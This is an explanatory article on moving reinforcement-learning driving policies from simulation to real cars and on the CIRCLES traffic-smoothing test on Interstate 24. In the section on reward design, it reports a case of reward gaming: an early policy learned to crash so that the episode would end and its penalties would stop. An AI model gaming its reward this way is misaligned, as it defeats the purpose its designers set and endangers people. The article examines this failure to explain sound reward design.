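The team also varied the simulator's physics. Each episode had a randomly chosen target speed, delay, steering error and level of noise in readings such as the car's speed, all fixed until the episode ended. In theory, a policy with memory can detect early in a drive that the car reacts late and compensate. On the road, policies trained this way drove poorly both with and without memory, and the one with memory did slightly worse. The team suspected that the random variations had not matched the real car, or that the network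 with memory had fitted the simulator too closely.

Randomising the simulation does not correct a mistake in the reward. Osiński's team rewarded the car for following straight lines between checkpoints, and on one bend the checkpoints were so far apart that the line crossed a kerb. They noticed the mistake only when the real car also drove over the kerb, and remarked that the behaviour had transferred precisely from simulation.

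Among the versions that drove reasonably well, simulation scores were also little help in predicting which would do best on the road. Wayve had found a similar problem in its 2019 tests. Osiński's team had more success recording a human driving the routes and measuring, frame by frame, how far each policy's steering differed from the human's. Versions with a smaller average difference tended to drive further without help, but the researchers called this result statistically weak.

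### Replacing the camera image with a map

A second approach is to give the policy an intermediate picture that looks much the same in the simulator and on the road. *Semantic segmentation* can produce such a picture, using a separate network to label each pixel with what it shows. Osiński's team used three labels: road, road marking and everything else. They trained the segmentation network partly on labelled photographs of real streets, but they trained the driving policy only on simulated images.

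Most versions of the policy received both the camera image and the labels. One received only the labels and drove almost as well as the basic version, which suggests that the labels contained most of the information it needed to steer on these routes.

Huang and colleagues' software labels the pixels of the front camera image, then uses the camera's height and angle to calculate where each pixel would lie on flat ground. This produces a view from above, like the map that CARLA can supply. On 200 simulated frames, the software marked 51% of the map as road, when the correct share was 31%. The map showed the road only about 20 metres ahead, and the areas marked as vehicles or pedestrians overlapped their true positions by less than 1%.

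The team therefore trained the policy in two stages. It first learned to use new controls suited to the van while still receiving CARLA's perfect maps, then practised with the rough maps it would have on the road. In simulation, the original policy completed 57% of its test routes with perfect maps and its old controls. The adapted policy completed 27% with rough maps and the new controls, and a policy given rough maps without any adaptation completed 20%. The benefit of the extra training is uncertain because 27% and 20% differ by only about two routes in 30, but the loss from worse maps and new controls is much clearer.

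MILER's simulator produces maps rather than camera images. It generates each map, 500 metres on each side, from random noise and labels each patch of ground as drivable, semi-drivable (such as tall grass) or blocked. Because the simulator has so little to render, Steinecker's team could run a billion training steps on one graphics processor in about 68 hours. In the real vehicle, another network produces the same kind of map by combining camera images with readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

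The policy then depends on the network that makes the map. On one lap of the test track, a MILER vehicle drove through a narrow gap between obstacles. On the next lap, in rain and fading light, the map showed the gap as too narrow to drive through, and the vehicle stopped.

In *Vision-based DRL Autonomous Driving Agent with Sim2Real Transfer*, Li and Okhrin (2023) tested this approach on a Duckiebot, a miniature robot car that drives on a model road. Their software reduced each camera image to the robot's distance and angle from the lane centre, plus the apparent spacing of circles on the back of the robot ahead. This makes transfer easier, but the spacing measurement depends on markers that real cars don't have.

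### Building the simulator from recorded drives

Instead of imitating the look of real roads, engineers can reuse recordings of them. Amini, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Control Policies for End-to-End Autonomous Driving From Data-Driven Simulation*, did this with a simulator called VISTA. A later paper, Amini, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *VISTA 2.0*, summarises the steps:

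1. The policy chooses an action, and a simple motion model works out where the virtual car would be next.
2. The software finds the recorded image taken closest to that position.
3. It estimates where the objects in the image lie in three dimensions.
4. It redraws the scene from the virtual car's position and gives the new image to the policy.

If the human driver stayed in the middle of the lane but the virtual car has drifted half a metre to the right, VISTA shifts the recorded view to match the virtual car's position. The policy can then practise recovering without anyone driving a real car toward the verge.

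In the 2020 work, the policy learned by RL from a sparse reward, without data on how the human driver had steered. The researchers tested it in a full-size car on roads that were not in its training data. They report that it recovered from near-crash positions more reliably than earlier imitation policies. They believed this was the first published case of a full-size autonomous car trained entirely in simulation, using only RL, that could drive on real roads. Whether the training was "entirely" in simulation depends on the definition, since VISTA's images come from real drives. Osiński's paper appeared slightly earlier, but its segmentation network used real labelled images.

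VISTA can redraw only what the camera recorded. If the virtual car moves far from the original path, VISTA needs views of surfaces that no image shows. A recorded lorry also won't brake or move aside for the virtual car, so the method is better suited to practising lane keeping than merging.

Later tests with VISTA used imitation learning, so they are not evidence about RL. The simulator supplied the images, and another program supplied the correct steering for the policies to copy. In the 2021 work, the policies on the real car had learned from a controller with access to the simulator's exact position data. *Learning Stability Attention in Vision-based End-to-end Driving Policies* (2023) describes a similar method on a full-size Lexus, with a simulator built from about two hours of driving.

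### Correcting for the real car as it drives

Steinecker's team in Munich deals with delays and tyres by running the simulated car alongside the real one. In their 2025 test, both cars start from the same position. The policy drives the simulated car, which responds just as it did in training. Conventional controllers then steer and accelerate the real car to follow the simulated one. For acceleration, the rule is:

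$$a_{\text{real}} = a_{\text{sim}} + 1.5\,(s_{\text{sim}} - s_{\text{real}}) + 1.0\,(v_{\text{sim}} - v_{\text{real}})$$

Here *a* is acceleration, *s* is the distance travelled along the path and *v* is speed. The real car aims for the point where the simulated car was a tenth of a second earlier. If it is 10 cm behind that point and 0.2 metres per second too slow, the rule adds 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35 m/s² to its acceleration. If the real car falls too far behind, the simulated car waits one step, and if the real car gets ahead, the simulated car takes two steps at once.

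The policy stays frozen, and the controllers correct the difference between the simulated and real cars whatever caused it, so nobody has to model the tyres exactly. The method assumes that the real car can follow the simulated one, which it can't do in a skid. The researchers suggest restarting the simulated car from the real car's position if the two get too far apart.

Steinecker and colleagues tested how closely a real car followed a simulated one on a 1.9 km paved route in a closed area, at up to about 40 km/h. The real car deviated from the simulated car's path by an average of 2.9 cm to either side, and its average error along the path was 6.8 cm. The largest error, half a metre, occurred as the car set off. They did not assess how well the policy drove.

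Huang's team used a simpler correction. Their policy outputs a curvature and a speed, and fixed code converts the curvature into a steering angle using the van's wheelbase. Another controller adjusts the throttle to reach the speed. Measuring the van and calibrating its camera and controls took about 30 minutes, so in principle the same policy could move to another vehicle without retraining.

Software can also estimate what kind of environment it is in. Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, trained a network to summarise recent actions and their results, and gave this summary to the policy as an extra input. While the summary is based on little data, the software evaluates each action by its worse possible outcomes. As data accumulate, it shifts toward using the average outcome.

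Han and Feng trained policies on a driving task with a cost limit of 20 and then tested them in unfamiliar environments. The average cost rose from 19 to 31 for a policy trained in only one environment, from 15 to 22 with domain randomisation, and from 14 to 17 with their method. Their method was more cautious than randomisation but earned a lower average reward. The unfamiliar environments were also simulated, and the researchers' safety argument assumes that real-world conditions fall within the range used in training. The argument may therefore not apply when a policy trained only on dry roads has to drive on ice.

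### Full-size tests in 2025 and 2026

MILER underwent the most extensive of the recent tests. Steinecker and colleagues sent two vehicles, weighing 1.8 and 2.5 tonnes, three times each around a 3 km test track with hairpin bends, construction barriers and patches of tall grass. The policy received a rough route and had to find its own way around obstacles. The vehicles covered 17.3 km without human intervention and reached 33.6 km/h. The researchers believe this is the first time an RL policy has driven a vehicle of this size above 30 km/h on such terrain. They list TADPO, another off-road system from 2026, at about 12 km/h.

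The same policy drove both vehicles, although training had used the wheelbase of only the lighter one. This is good evidence that the correction for the vehicle's response works. On an easier 1.8 km track, the two vehicles' paths differed by an average of 12 cm when each used its own sensors and by 8 cm when both received identical maps. Using identical maps also reduced the average difference in speed by about half. A good part of the remaining gap therefore came from differences in sensor data rather than the vehicles.

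The policy drove less well in some places. After a billion training steps, it had still not learned to swing wide before a hairpin bend, as a human would. It slowed down properly for one construction barrier but approached the next too fast.

Huang and colleagues tested their van on three tasks: following another vehicle, driving around an obstacle and dealing with a stop sign. They tried each of two policies 20 times per task, all on one day in December 2025. A safety layer limited the van to 15 km/h, and a safety driver was ready to take over. The policy trained with the DriveVLM-RL reward succeeded 18 times at following, 16 at the obstacle and 15 at the stop sign. The other succeeded 14, 5 and 2 times. Both ran through the same software, so the large differences on the last two tasks probably come from how the policies were trained.

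Fifteen successes in twenty attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 53% to 89%. The success rates on the road were higher than the policy's 27% in simulation, but the road tasks were much easier. The policy had learned to drive in only one town. In other simulated towns, it completed at most 10% of the routes, even when the team used the original policy and CARLA's perfect maps. Better transfer to the van would therefore not have helped.

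Another check raises doubts about how strongly the policy reacts to people. When the researchers replayed recorded images from the stop-sign task, the policy's speed output fell from 32.4 to 30.0 km/h with a pedestrian in view. They caution that a replay only roughly approximates driving, because the policy's outputs don't affect the next image. The speed cap would have reduced both speeds to 15 km/h, so it is hard to say what the van would have done without the cap.

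| Test | Vehicle and route | Top speed | Amount of driving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osiński and colleagues, 2019 | Full-size car, nine street routes | 30 km/h | Over 400 drives | Substantial distances without help; quality varied widely between versions |
| Amini and colleagues, 2020 | Full-size car, roads not used in training | – | – | Followed the road and recovered from near-crash positions |
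| Steinecker and colleagues, 2025 | Full-size car, closed paved route | About 40 km/h | 1.9 km | Average sideways error of 2.9 cm |
| Huang and colleagues, 2026 | Electric van, three tasks | 15 km/h | 60 attempts with the better policy | 49 successes |
| Steinecker and colleagues, 2026 | Two vehicles, test track with off-road sections | 33.6 km/h | 17.3 km | No interventions, but one vehicle stopped before the end |

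A dash marks a detail missing from the public summaries of Amini's work.

Policies trained in simulation have also worked on small robots, at speeds where mistakes are harmless. *Sim-to-Real Aware End-to-End Learning Environment for Micromobility* (2026) describes a WHILL Model CR, a motorised chair adapted for research, that steered around obstacles in a laboratory corridor using one camera. It had no collisions in the real trials, but its path varied more than in simulation. Its top speed was 0.3 metres per second, about a quarter of walking pace.

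### Short routes and quiet roads

The results are hard to compare because the teams defined success differently. When a MILER vehicle stopped at the narrow gap, its distance still counted as driving without human intervention. In Huang's test, a van that stopped safely but never finished would have counted as a failure. Stopping is often the right response to uncertainty, but stopping in a live lane can cause a crash.

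The distances are also short. If MILER's vehicles needed human intervention at random, once every 5.8 km on average, they would still have had about a 5% chance of covering 17.3 km without any. The test therefore can't rule out a rate of nearly one intervention every 6 km, even on that track.

The teams prepared their routes in advance. Osiński's team built simulated copies of about half of its real test routes for training. Huang's team recorded 47 route points by driving the van along the road once, and Steinecker's 2025 car followed a path that a person had driven earlier. A passenger car would also have to cope with a closed road or a wrong map.

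Higher speeds would need sensors that reach further ahead. MILER's map extends at most 30 metres in front of the vehicle. With the gentle braking the policy is allowed to use, stopping takes 21 metres from 30 km/h, 28 metres from 35 km/h and at least 48 metres from 50 km/h. In training, the policy stayed slow even when the simulator set a target speed above 40 km/h, probably because it could not have stopped within the area it could observe.

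Dense traffic is a larger omission. Steinecker's team left moving road users for future work, and Huang's van encountered them only in staged tasks. Osiński's car drove among real traffic, but its policy was trained without any. RL-trained cruise controllers have controlled vehicle speed in heavy traffic on Interstate 24 in the US, but a person still steered.

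## What did the 100-car traffic-smoothing test on Interstate 24 show?

In November 2022, a university-led group called CIRCLES put about 100 cars with experimental cruise control into rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. Most of the cars used a frozen policy trained by RL in simulation. The policy chose the cruise control's settings, and a person steered. Vehicles close behind the test cars drove at steadier speeds than vehicles further back, which suggests that the policy reduced stop-and-go driving. The amount of fuel saved is much less certain, because nobody knows how the same traffic would have moved without the test cars.

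### How one car can calm a jam

Stop-and-go waves can form in dense traffic without an accident or roadworks. One driver slows a little, the driver behind reacts late and brakes slightly harder, and the braking grows from car to car until someone has to stop. Cars leave the front of the jam while others join the back, so the jam travels backwards along the road. Every driver who reaches it has to brake and then accelerate again.

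The repeated acceleration wastes fuel. A 1,500 kg car that speeds up from 5 to 25 metres per second gains 450 kilojoules of kinetic energy, and its brakes turn that energy into heat at the next wave. If the speed varies only between 10 and 20 metres per second, the car gains half as much, 225 kilojoules.

A single car can reduce these swings for many others. If it keeps a larger gap than usual, it can brake more gently than the car ahead and let the gap shrink. The drivers behind it can then brake more gently too.

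*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces the Nashville test to a 2016 experiment in Arizona, in which people drove around a circular track until traffic waves formed, and one car then switched to automatic speed control. The variance of the cars' speeds fell by 50 to 80% and their fuel consumption by 20 to 40%, according to *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024). The controlled car followed a hand-written rule rather than an RL policy. Traffic is also easy to smooth on a ring, because every wave must pass through the controlled car and nobody can overtake it.

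### Five mornings near Nashville

The CIRCLES test ran from Monday 14 to Friday 18 November 2022. Of the 702 people who answered the group's call for drivers, 170 attended a training session, and about 100 could be on the road at a time. They drove in loops, generally between 6:30 and 9:30 in the morning. Two thirds drove a route of about 11.6 km each way in lane 2 or 3, and the rest drove one of about 10.6 km in lane 4. The main fleet used the experimental controller only when driving west, the direction of the morning congestion.

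| Day | Main fleet | Smaller trials | Reported problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Over 80 Nissans with ordinary cruise control | 5 cars with RL | Traffic information missing; wrong speed setting when stopped |
| Tuesday | None, because of bad weather | 8 cars with RL | None |
| Wednesday | Over 80 Nissans with RL | 10 cars with RL in both directions | Traffic server offline for about 10 minutes |
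| Thursday | Over 80 Nissans with RL | 10 cars with a software fix | Traffic server slow or not responding |
| Friday | About 100 Nissans with RL | None | None |

Friday was therefore the only day the whole fleet used RL without a reported fault. A simulator would be unlikely to reveal some of the faults. On Monday, for example, the cruise control's speed setting jumped to 59 mph (95 km/h) when a car came to a full stop. The software also compared successive GPS positions to check whether a car was heading west, and small errors in those positions could make a stationary car appear to be heading east.

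The researchers fixed such problems by the next morning, but the policy did not learn from the week's driving. They had exported the trained network as a finished file, and the changes Jang and colleagues list were to the code around it.

The controlled cars' share of traffic is hard to determine. The researchers' simulations mostly assumed 4%. On the road, about 1% of recorded data points came from the test cars. That average includes both directions, quieter hours and Tuesday, when hardly any test cars were out, so the share in the westbound rush hour was probably higher.

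### Training on replayed recordings

Engineers could not have trained this policy by copying ordinary drivers, because ordinary driving causes the waves. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues from the same project, describes a controller trained by RL. This controller differs from the one in the Nissans, but the two share a simulator, a training algorithm and most of a reward function.

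The simulated road has one lane. The lead car repeats the speeds of a real car the researchers recorded on Interstate 24. The RL-controlled car follows it, with 24 simulated human drivers behind. A standard formula sets each simulated driver's acceleration from the car's speed, its gap to the car ahead and how fast that gap is closing. Lichtlé's team chose the formula's settings so that waves grow whenever traffic is slower than 18 metres per second, or 65 km/h.

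The front car can't react to the policy, but a real driver would barely react to the car behind either.

The policy receives:

- its own speed, including the speeds over the last half second
- the speed of the car ahead and the gap to it
- the smallest and largest gaps that fixed code allows
- target speeds for its current position and for points 200 metres, 500 metres and 1 km ahead

Its output is an acceleration between −3 and 1.5 m/s². During training, the policy could change this once a second.

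The team trained it with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which belongs to a family called policy gradient methods. They adjust the policy's parameters θ in this direction:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; G_t\big]$$

Here *G* is the total discounted reward that followed the action *a*. Adjusting the policy in this direction increases an action's probability more when more reward followed it. PPO compares *G* with a second network's estimate, so an action becomes more likely only if it turned out better than expected. PPO also limits how much one update can change the policy.

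The second network's estimates were more accurate because it received information that no real car would have, such as the total fuel used so far and which part of the recording was playing. The car doesn't need this network on the road, so it can drive without the extra information.

Unlike Wayve's algorithm, PPO discards each batch of driving data after a few updates, which is practical because simulated data is easy to generate. Training ran for 2,500 rounds and took about six hours on 90 processors. The published batch sizes are inconsistent, implying either about 145 or about 260 days of simulated driving.

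All of this driving came from four recordings, cut into 50-second pieces. The team chose recordings with many waves because a policy can learn little about smoothing from traffic that already flows freely. The discount factor was 0.999, so a reward at the end of a 50-second episode still counted about 95% as much as an immediate one. The policy needed this long horizon because a change in the controlled car's speed takes time to reach the cars at the back.

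### Why fuel alone is a bad reward

The reward at each step had four parts, all of them penalties:

$$r = -\,0.06\,\bar{E} \;-\; 0.02\,a^2 \;-\; 0.6\,[\text{gap outside limits}] \;-\; 0.005\,\frac{h}{v}$$

*Ē* is the average rate at which the RL-controlled car and the 24 cars behind it use fuel, and *a* is the acceleration. The bracket equals 1 if the gap is too small or too large and 0 otherwise. In the last term, *h* is the gap in metres and *v* is the car's speed, so *h*/*v* is the time the car would take to cover the gap. This term applies only when the gap is over 10 metres and the speed is over 1 metre per second.

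If the only penalty were for fuel use, the best policy might be to stop, because a stationary car burns very little fuel, but this would hold up everyone behind it. The policy could also keep a gap so large that the car never had to react to the one ahead. Other drivers would soon fill the gap or lose patience.

Jang and colleagues describe how earlier reward functions failed. The first penalised only the car's own fuel use and acceleration. The resulting policy left large gaps and learned to crash, because crashing ended the episode and stopped the penalties. With Wayve's reward function, by contrast, ending an episode early reduced the total reward.

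For the second version, the researchers gave the policy one point for every step and penalised gaps outside the limits. The simulated cars still crashed. Most of the policies increased fuel use, and those that saved fuel in their own car did not reduce fuel use for the traffic as a whole.

The third version also counted the fuel used by the cars behind, and used a longer horizon. The crashes and the stopping disappeared, and the traffic travelled 20% further per gallon, but the policy now kept the largest gap the rules allowed. The fourth version fixed this with a small penalty on the size of the gap, and the improvement in miles per gallon rose to 23%.

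The weights in Lichtlé's version keep this last penalty small. A three-second gap incurs a penalty of 0.015 points per step, compared with 0.18 for the hardest braking and 0.6 for a gap outside the limits. The policy can therefore open a gap when a wave is coming, but the penalty slightly favors closing it afterwards.

### Rules for small and large gaps

A failsafe wrapper overrode the policy when the gap became too small. It estimated how soon the car would hit the one ahead, but used an exaggerated value for the car's own speed *v*:

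$$v_{\text{diff}} = v\left(1 + \tfrac{4}{30}\right) + 1 - v_{\text{lead}}$$

If the gap would close in less than six seconds at this speed difference, the code overrode the policy and braked at 3 m/s².

If both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the true speed difference is zero, so a rule based on it would not react even if the cars were a metre apart. With the exaggerated speed, the difference is 34 + 1 − 30 = 5 metres per second, and the smallest allowed gap is 6 × 5 = 30 metres, which the car covers in one second. If the car ahead slows to 25 metres per second, the smallest allowed gap doubles to 60 metres. If both cars are travelling at 10 metres per second, the smallest allowed gap is 14 metres.

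This rule could not prevent every collision by itself. Suppose the two cars are 30 metres apart, both travelling at 30 metres per second, and the one in front brakes hard at 8 m/s². It stops after 56 metres, so the car behind has 86 metres in which to stop. If the car behind brakes at 3 m/s², it needs 150 metres. Lichtlé and colleagues write that they add another safety layer when they run the controller in a real car.

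A second rule closed large gaps. The code made the car accelerate at 1.5 m/s² if the gap exceeded 120 metres or the distance the car would travel in six seconds at its current speed, whichever was greater. At 30 metres per second, the threshold was 180 metres. On an empty road, the software treated the gap as very large, so the car sped up to the speed limit.

The policy lost 0.6 points whenever the gap was outside these limits, which discouraged it from triggering the rules. Without the penalty, it could have learned to rely on the failsafe wrapper to brake.

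### From the simulator to a Nissan

The Nashville test used two layers of control. A program on a server, the *speed planner*, calculated a target speed for each part of the highway and sent it to the cars over the mobile network. A controller in each car then controlled the car using the target speed and data from the car's own sensors.

The planner needed data on where traffic was slow. The data company INRIX supplied average speeds for stretches of road about 800 metres long, updated every minute but roughly three minutes late. A car at 40 km/h covers 2 km in that time, so a jam could have moved or dissolved before the data reached the planner. The test cars also reported their own speed and position every second, which gave the planner fresher data for the places where they were driving.

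Lichtlé's controller sets the acceleration directly. This gives precise control, but Lee and colleagues explain that the car has to ignore its own acceleration commands, including those from its safety systems. In the Nissans, the controller changed the built-in adaptive cruise control's maximum speed and its gap to the car ahead (about 1.2, 1.5 or 2 seconds), much as a driver does with the buttons on the steering wheel. The carmaker's software still did the braking and accelerating.

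This made it possible to equip many more cars, but the policy had less information. It received only a signal that there was a car within about 80 metres ahead, because the carmaker's system did not pass on the exact distance it used. The researchers therefore trained new networks with a model of how a car's cruise control responds to its settings, a simple way to narrow the sim-to-real gap.

The software in the Nissans used one network below 60 mph (97 km/h) and another above it. The first smoothed slow traffic well, but on a clear road it cut the average speed in the simulator by more than a quarter. The second drove at normal speeds on a clear road but did little smoothing. The new reward kept the penalties for fuel use, acceleration and gaps outside the limits, but replaced the fourth penalty with one for deviating from the planner's target speed.

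After test drivers commented on the ride, the researchers limited the speed setting to at most 15 mph below or 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second. The setting also always had to be between 20 and 73 mph. If a car averaged 40 mph and the network's output was 60, the code reduced the setting to 45. In a stationary car the setting was always 20 mph, and the built-in cruise control had to keep the car from hitting the one in front.

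### Which cars used RL?

The 100-car fleet was mixed, though the large majority were probably Nissan Rogues. Jang and colleagues write that the RL controller ran on 100 Rogues, but Lee and colleagues describe a fleet of 100 cars that included Nissan Rogues, Cadillac XT5s and Toyota RAV4s. Jang and colleagues also mention Toyotas with a different controller, and elsewhere put the number of cars suited to the RL policy at "nearly 100", so their figure of 100 Rogues is probably rounded.

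The Toyotas accepted acceleration commands, and engineers had probably designed their controller by hand. CSL@Vanderbilt's publication list, *Smoothing Methods*, includes a 2025 paper by Amaury Hayat on such controllers. Its title claims experimental evidence that a single automated vehicle can dissipate waves in dense traffic. The Cadillacs took the same kind of commands as the Nissans, but it is less clear which controller they used.

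The Nissans therefore used a different controller from the one in Lichtlé's paper, so the paper's simulated savings do not show how much the Nashville fleet would save.

### Savings in simulation

Lichtlé and colleagues tested their policy on six recordings they had not used for training, simulating 200 cars for each. They compared the traffic's miles per gallon with that of a run in which simulated humans drove every car.

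| Recording | 4% controlled, one lane | 4% controlled, with lane changes | 10% controlled, with lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mostly free-flowing) | +4.3% | +6.1% | +8.4% |
| 2 | +7.0% | +9.4% | +12.6% |
| 3 | +9.0% | +7.2% | +14.5% |
| 4 | +9.2% | +8.5% | +13.2% |
| 5 | +17.1% | +8.4% | +15.8% |
| 6 (many waves) | +20.0% | +15.4% | +18.6% |

The paper's headline figure is a fuel saving of over 15% with 4% of cars under control, on recordings with many waves. The table shows gains in distance per gallon, which are larger than the corresponding fuel savings. A car that travels 15.4% further per gallon uses 13.3% less fuel for the same trip. With lane changes, the average gain across the six recordings was 9.2%, or a fuel saving of about 8%.

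Lane changes halved the gain on recording 5. When a controlled car opens a gap to absorb a wave, another driver can move into it, leaving the car less room. On the wave-heavy recording, the controlled cars also reduced the number of vehicles passing per hour by about 5%, because the larger gaps take up road space.

The policy depended only partly on the speed planner. Without the planner's target speeds, the one-lane gain on recording 6 fell from 20% to 17%. This is reassuring given the server failures in Nashville, but the Nissans' policy received less information about the car ahead and may have depended more on the planner.

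Jang and colleagues also compared the controller used in the Nissans with several hand-designed ones in simulation, again assuming that 4% of cars were controlled. Where the table gives two figures, each is for a different version of the speed planner.

| Simulated traffic | No controlled cars | Best hand-designed controller | RL controller used in the Nissans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 33.6 mpg | 35.0 or 35.3 mpg | 34.6 mpg |
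| Stop-and-go wave | 37.9 mpg | 44.6 or 43.2 mpg | 46.0 or 49.2 mpg |
| Free-flowing | 36.9 mpg | 43.8 or 43.7 mpg | 36.8 mpg |

RL performed best in the stop-and-go wave, which it had trained for, and slightly worse than the best hand-designed controller in the bottleneck. In free-flowing traffic, the hand-designed controller saved fuel by slowing everyone from about 72 to 61 mph, which many drivers would not accept, while the RL controller left the traffic almost unchanged. RL is therefore a reasonable choice for this job, but not clearly better than ordinary engineering.

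The researchers also tried imitation learning, using DAgger to train a controller to copy a hand-designed controller instead of a human. The hand-designed expert used live traffic data from further down the road, while the copy used only its own car's sensors. In ten simulated scenarios, the expert cut energy use by an average of 16.6% and the copy by 14.5%.

All these savings depend on how the simulated drivers behave. Lichtlé's team set them to amplify waves at low speed, and the more strongly they do this, the more a controller can save. If real drivers in Nashville leave larger gaps or look further ahead than the simulated ones, the savings would be smaller.

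### What the cameras recorded

The highway has a measuring system, I-24 MOTION, with 276 cameras on poles along 6.8 km of road. Software follows each vehicle in the video and calculates its position and speed. The software produced about 600,000 vehicle tracks each morning, but they averaged only 311 metres because it often loses a vehicle at a bridge or between two cameras.

The cameras can't measure fuel use, so Jang and colleagues estimated it from each vehicle's type, speed and acceleration and the slope of the road. The lack of a baseline was a larger difficulty, because traffic varies so much from day to day that the researchers did not consider it viable to compare fuel use across days.

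They compared vehicles on the same mornings instead. For each vehicle, they measured the distance to the nearest active test car ahead and sorted the data into 50-metre bands. They used data from 7 to 9 a.m. on Wednesday, Thursday and Friday, which gave over 2.5 million data points per band. If the test cars smoothed traffic, vehicles close behind them should drive more steadily than vehicles far behind.

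The results fit this prediction. Variation in speed and the estimated rate of fuel use both rose with distance behind a test car. Jang's team call these findings preliminary and write that further analysis could change their conclusions.

Average speed was also lower close behind the test cars. Jang and colleagues attribute this to the test cars slowing down to open gaps, but part of the pattern could arise even if the test cars had no effect. A vehicle that passes 30 seconds after a test car is 300 metres behind it in traffic moving at 10 metres per second, but 900 metres behind at 30 metres per second. The nearest bands therefore contain more slow traffic and the distant ones a wider mix of speeds, which alone could make speeds vary less in the nearest bands.

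The fuel result has a related weakness if, as it appears, the researchers measured fuel per second. A slower car usually burns less per second but takes longer to cover each kilometre. For example, a car that burns 0.6 grams per second at 10 metres per second uses 60 grams per kilometre, while one that burns 0.7 grams per second at 12 metres per second uses about 58. To show a saving, the analysis would have to compare fuel per kilometre.

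Another comparison partly avoids mixing slow and fast traffic. Using data from one hour on Friday, the researchers measured the spread of speeds and accelerations among vehicles travelling slower than 23 metres per second (83 km/h). The measure was 10.2 for vehicles up to 300 metres behind a test car and 14.4 for those 300 to 600 metres behind. This means the closer group's values covered an area about 16% smaller on a graph of speed against acceleration. This comparison is the better evidence for smoothing, but it covers a single hour and uses only one in a thousand data points.

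Jang's team also compared whole days, despite their doubts about doing so for fuel. Speeds varied less on Friday, with the RL controller, than on Monday, when most of the Nissans used ordinary cruise control, or on Tuesday. The team treated Tuesday as the day without test cars, but their schedule lists eight RL cars for that day, and they warned that bad weather may have affected the results. Monday is the more useful comparison because a similar fleet was on the road, but one Monday and one Friday can differ for many reasons.

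The millions of data points make the evidence look more precise than it is. An average track has 440 points, so 2.5 million points amount to about 5,700 tracks, and many of the tracked vehicles were in the same traffic waves. The analysis covers only three mornings, two of them with server trouble. A firmer estimate would need many more mornings, with the controller switched on or off at random.

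*Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), brainai-pro.pages.dev's summary of a Berkeley blog post, gives energy savings of 15 to 20% around the controlled cars. This figure is second-hand, and Jang and colleagues' field analysis does not give a percentage for fuel savings. Even if the figure is correct, it applies to traffic near the controlled cars, not to the whole highway.

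The test shows that an RL policy can control the speed of many ordinary cars in heavy traffic, at least with the carmaker's cruise control between the policy and the brakes. The evidence that the policy smoothed traffic is moderate, and the evidence on fuel use is weak.

### Speed limits chosen by RL

Interstate 24 also has a system that uses RL to control speed limits instead of cars. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes several learned controllers that act together to change the limits on electronic signs as traffic changes. A lower limit before a jam has much the same purpose as the speed planner's targets, because drivers who arrive more slowly don't have to brake as hard.

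A highway authority can't let a policy post just any speed limit, so fixed rules *mask* the forbidden choices, which means the software removes them before the policy chooses. Suppose neighbouring signs may differ by at most 10 mph, and the next sign shows 40. If the policy gives a probability of 0.5 to a limit of 70, 0.3 to 50 and 0.2 to 40, the mask sets the first to zero and scales the others up to 0.6 and 0.4.

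Unlike a failsafe wrapper, a mask never changes an action after the policy has chosen it. Masking works well when the policy chooses from a short list of speed limits, but acceleration can take any value within a range, so it is often simpler to override the policy's choice.

The signs need no equipment in the cars and can reach every driver on the road, but they work only if drivers obey them. A Nissan in the 2022 test changed its speed without its driver having to react.

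## How do companies combine imitation with reinforcement learning?

Companies usually start with imitation because people set a good example for most driving, though not for the traffic smoothing tested in Nashville. The companies then look for situations in which the imitated policy fails and rebuild them in *closed-loop simulation*, where the policy's actions change what happens next. The policy learns there by trial and error, in a stage called *RL post-training*. The car then uses the resulting policy, which does not learn while driving.

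Huawei, Nuro and NVIDIA have used real vehicles to test policies trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning (RL), and Waymo says RL helps train the software in its driverless cars. But nearly all the published evidence that RL improved driving comes from simulation.

### Waymo's early work

Even a large collection of driving recordings contains few near-accidents. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, trained a policy at Waymo on 30 million examples and found that plain imitation could not handle complex situations. They altered some recordings so that the car left the road or hit something, and penalised the network for those outcomes. The resulting policy drove a real car, but it had learned from recordings, some of them altered, rather than from the results of its own actions.

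Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, added RL. They used more than 100,000 miles (160,000 km) of human driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second pieces, and trained a policy to maximise a sum of two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t,a_t)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

The first term is the usual discounted reward, which the policy earns by driving in simulation. The second rises when the policy gives a high probability to the actions people took in the recordings *D*, and λ sets its weight. Both terms guide the policy in situations that the recordings cover. In a situation they lack, such as a car about to scrape a lorry, the policy relies mainly on the reward.

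The reward could be simple because imitation already taught the policy to follow its route and behave normally:

$$R = \min(d_{\text{car}} - 1,\; 0) + \mathrm{clip}(-1 - d_{\text{edge}},\; -2,\; 0)$$

Here *d*<sub>car</sub> is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, and *d*<sub>edge</sub> is the distance in metres past the edge of the road, which is negative while the car is on the road. "Clip" limits the second part to between −2 and 0. A car that passes 40 cm from a parked van, well inside the road edge, receives −0.6. A car half a metre off the road, with no vehicle near it, receives −1.5. Neither part rewards the car for moving forward.

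A separate network ranked the recordings by how likely another Waymo planner was to crash or nearly crash in them. Lu's team then compared four training methods, each using the hardest tenth of the recordings. A failure means the car hit something or left the road.

| Training method | Failures in the hardest 1% of situations | Failures in all situations | Distance covered, compared with the human |
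|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation in closed-loop simulation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| RL alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
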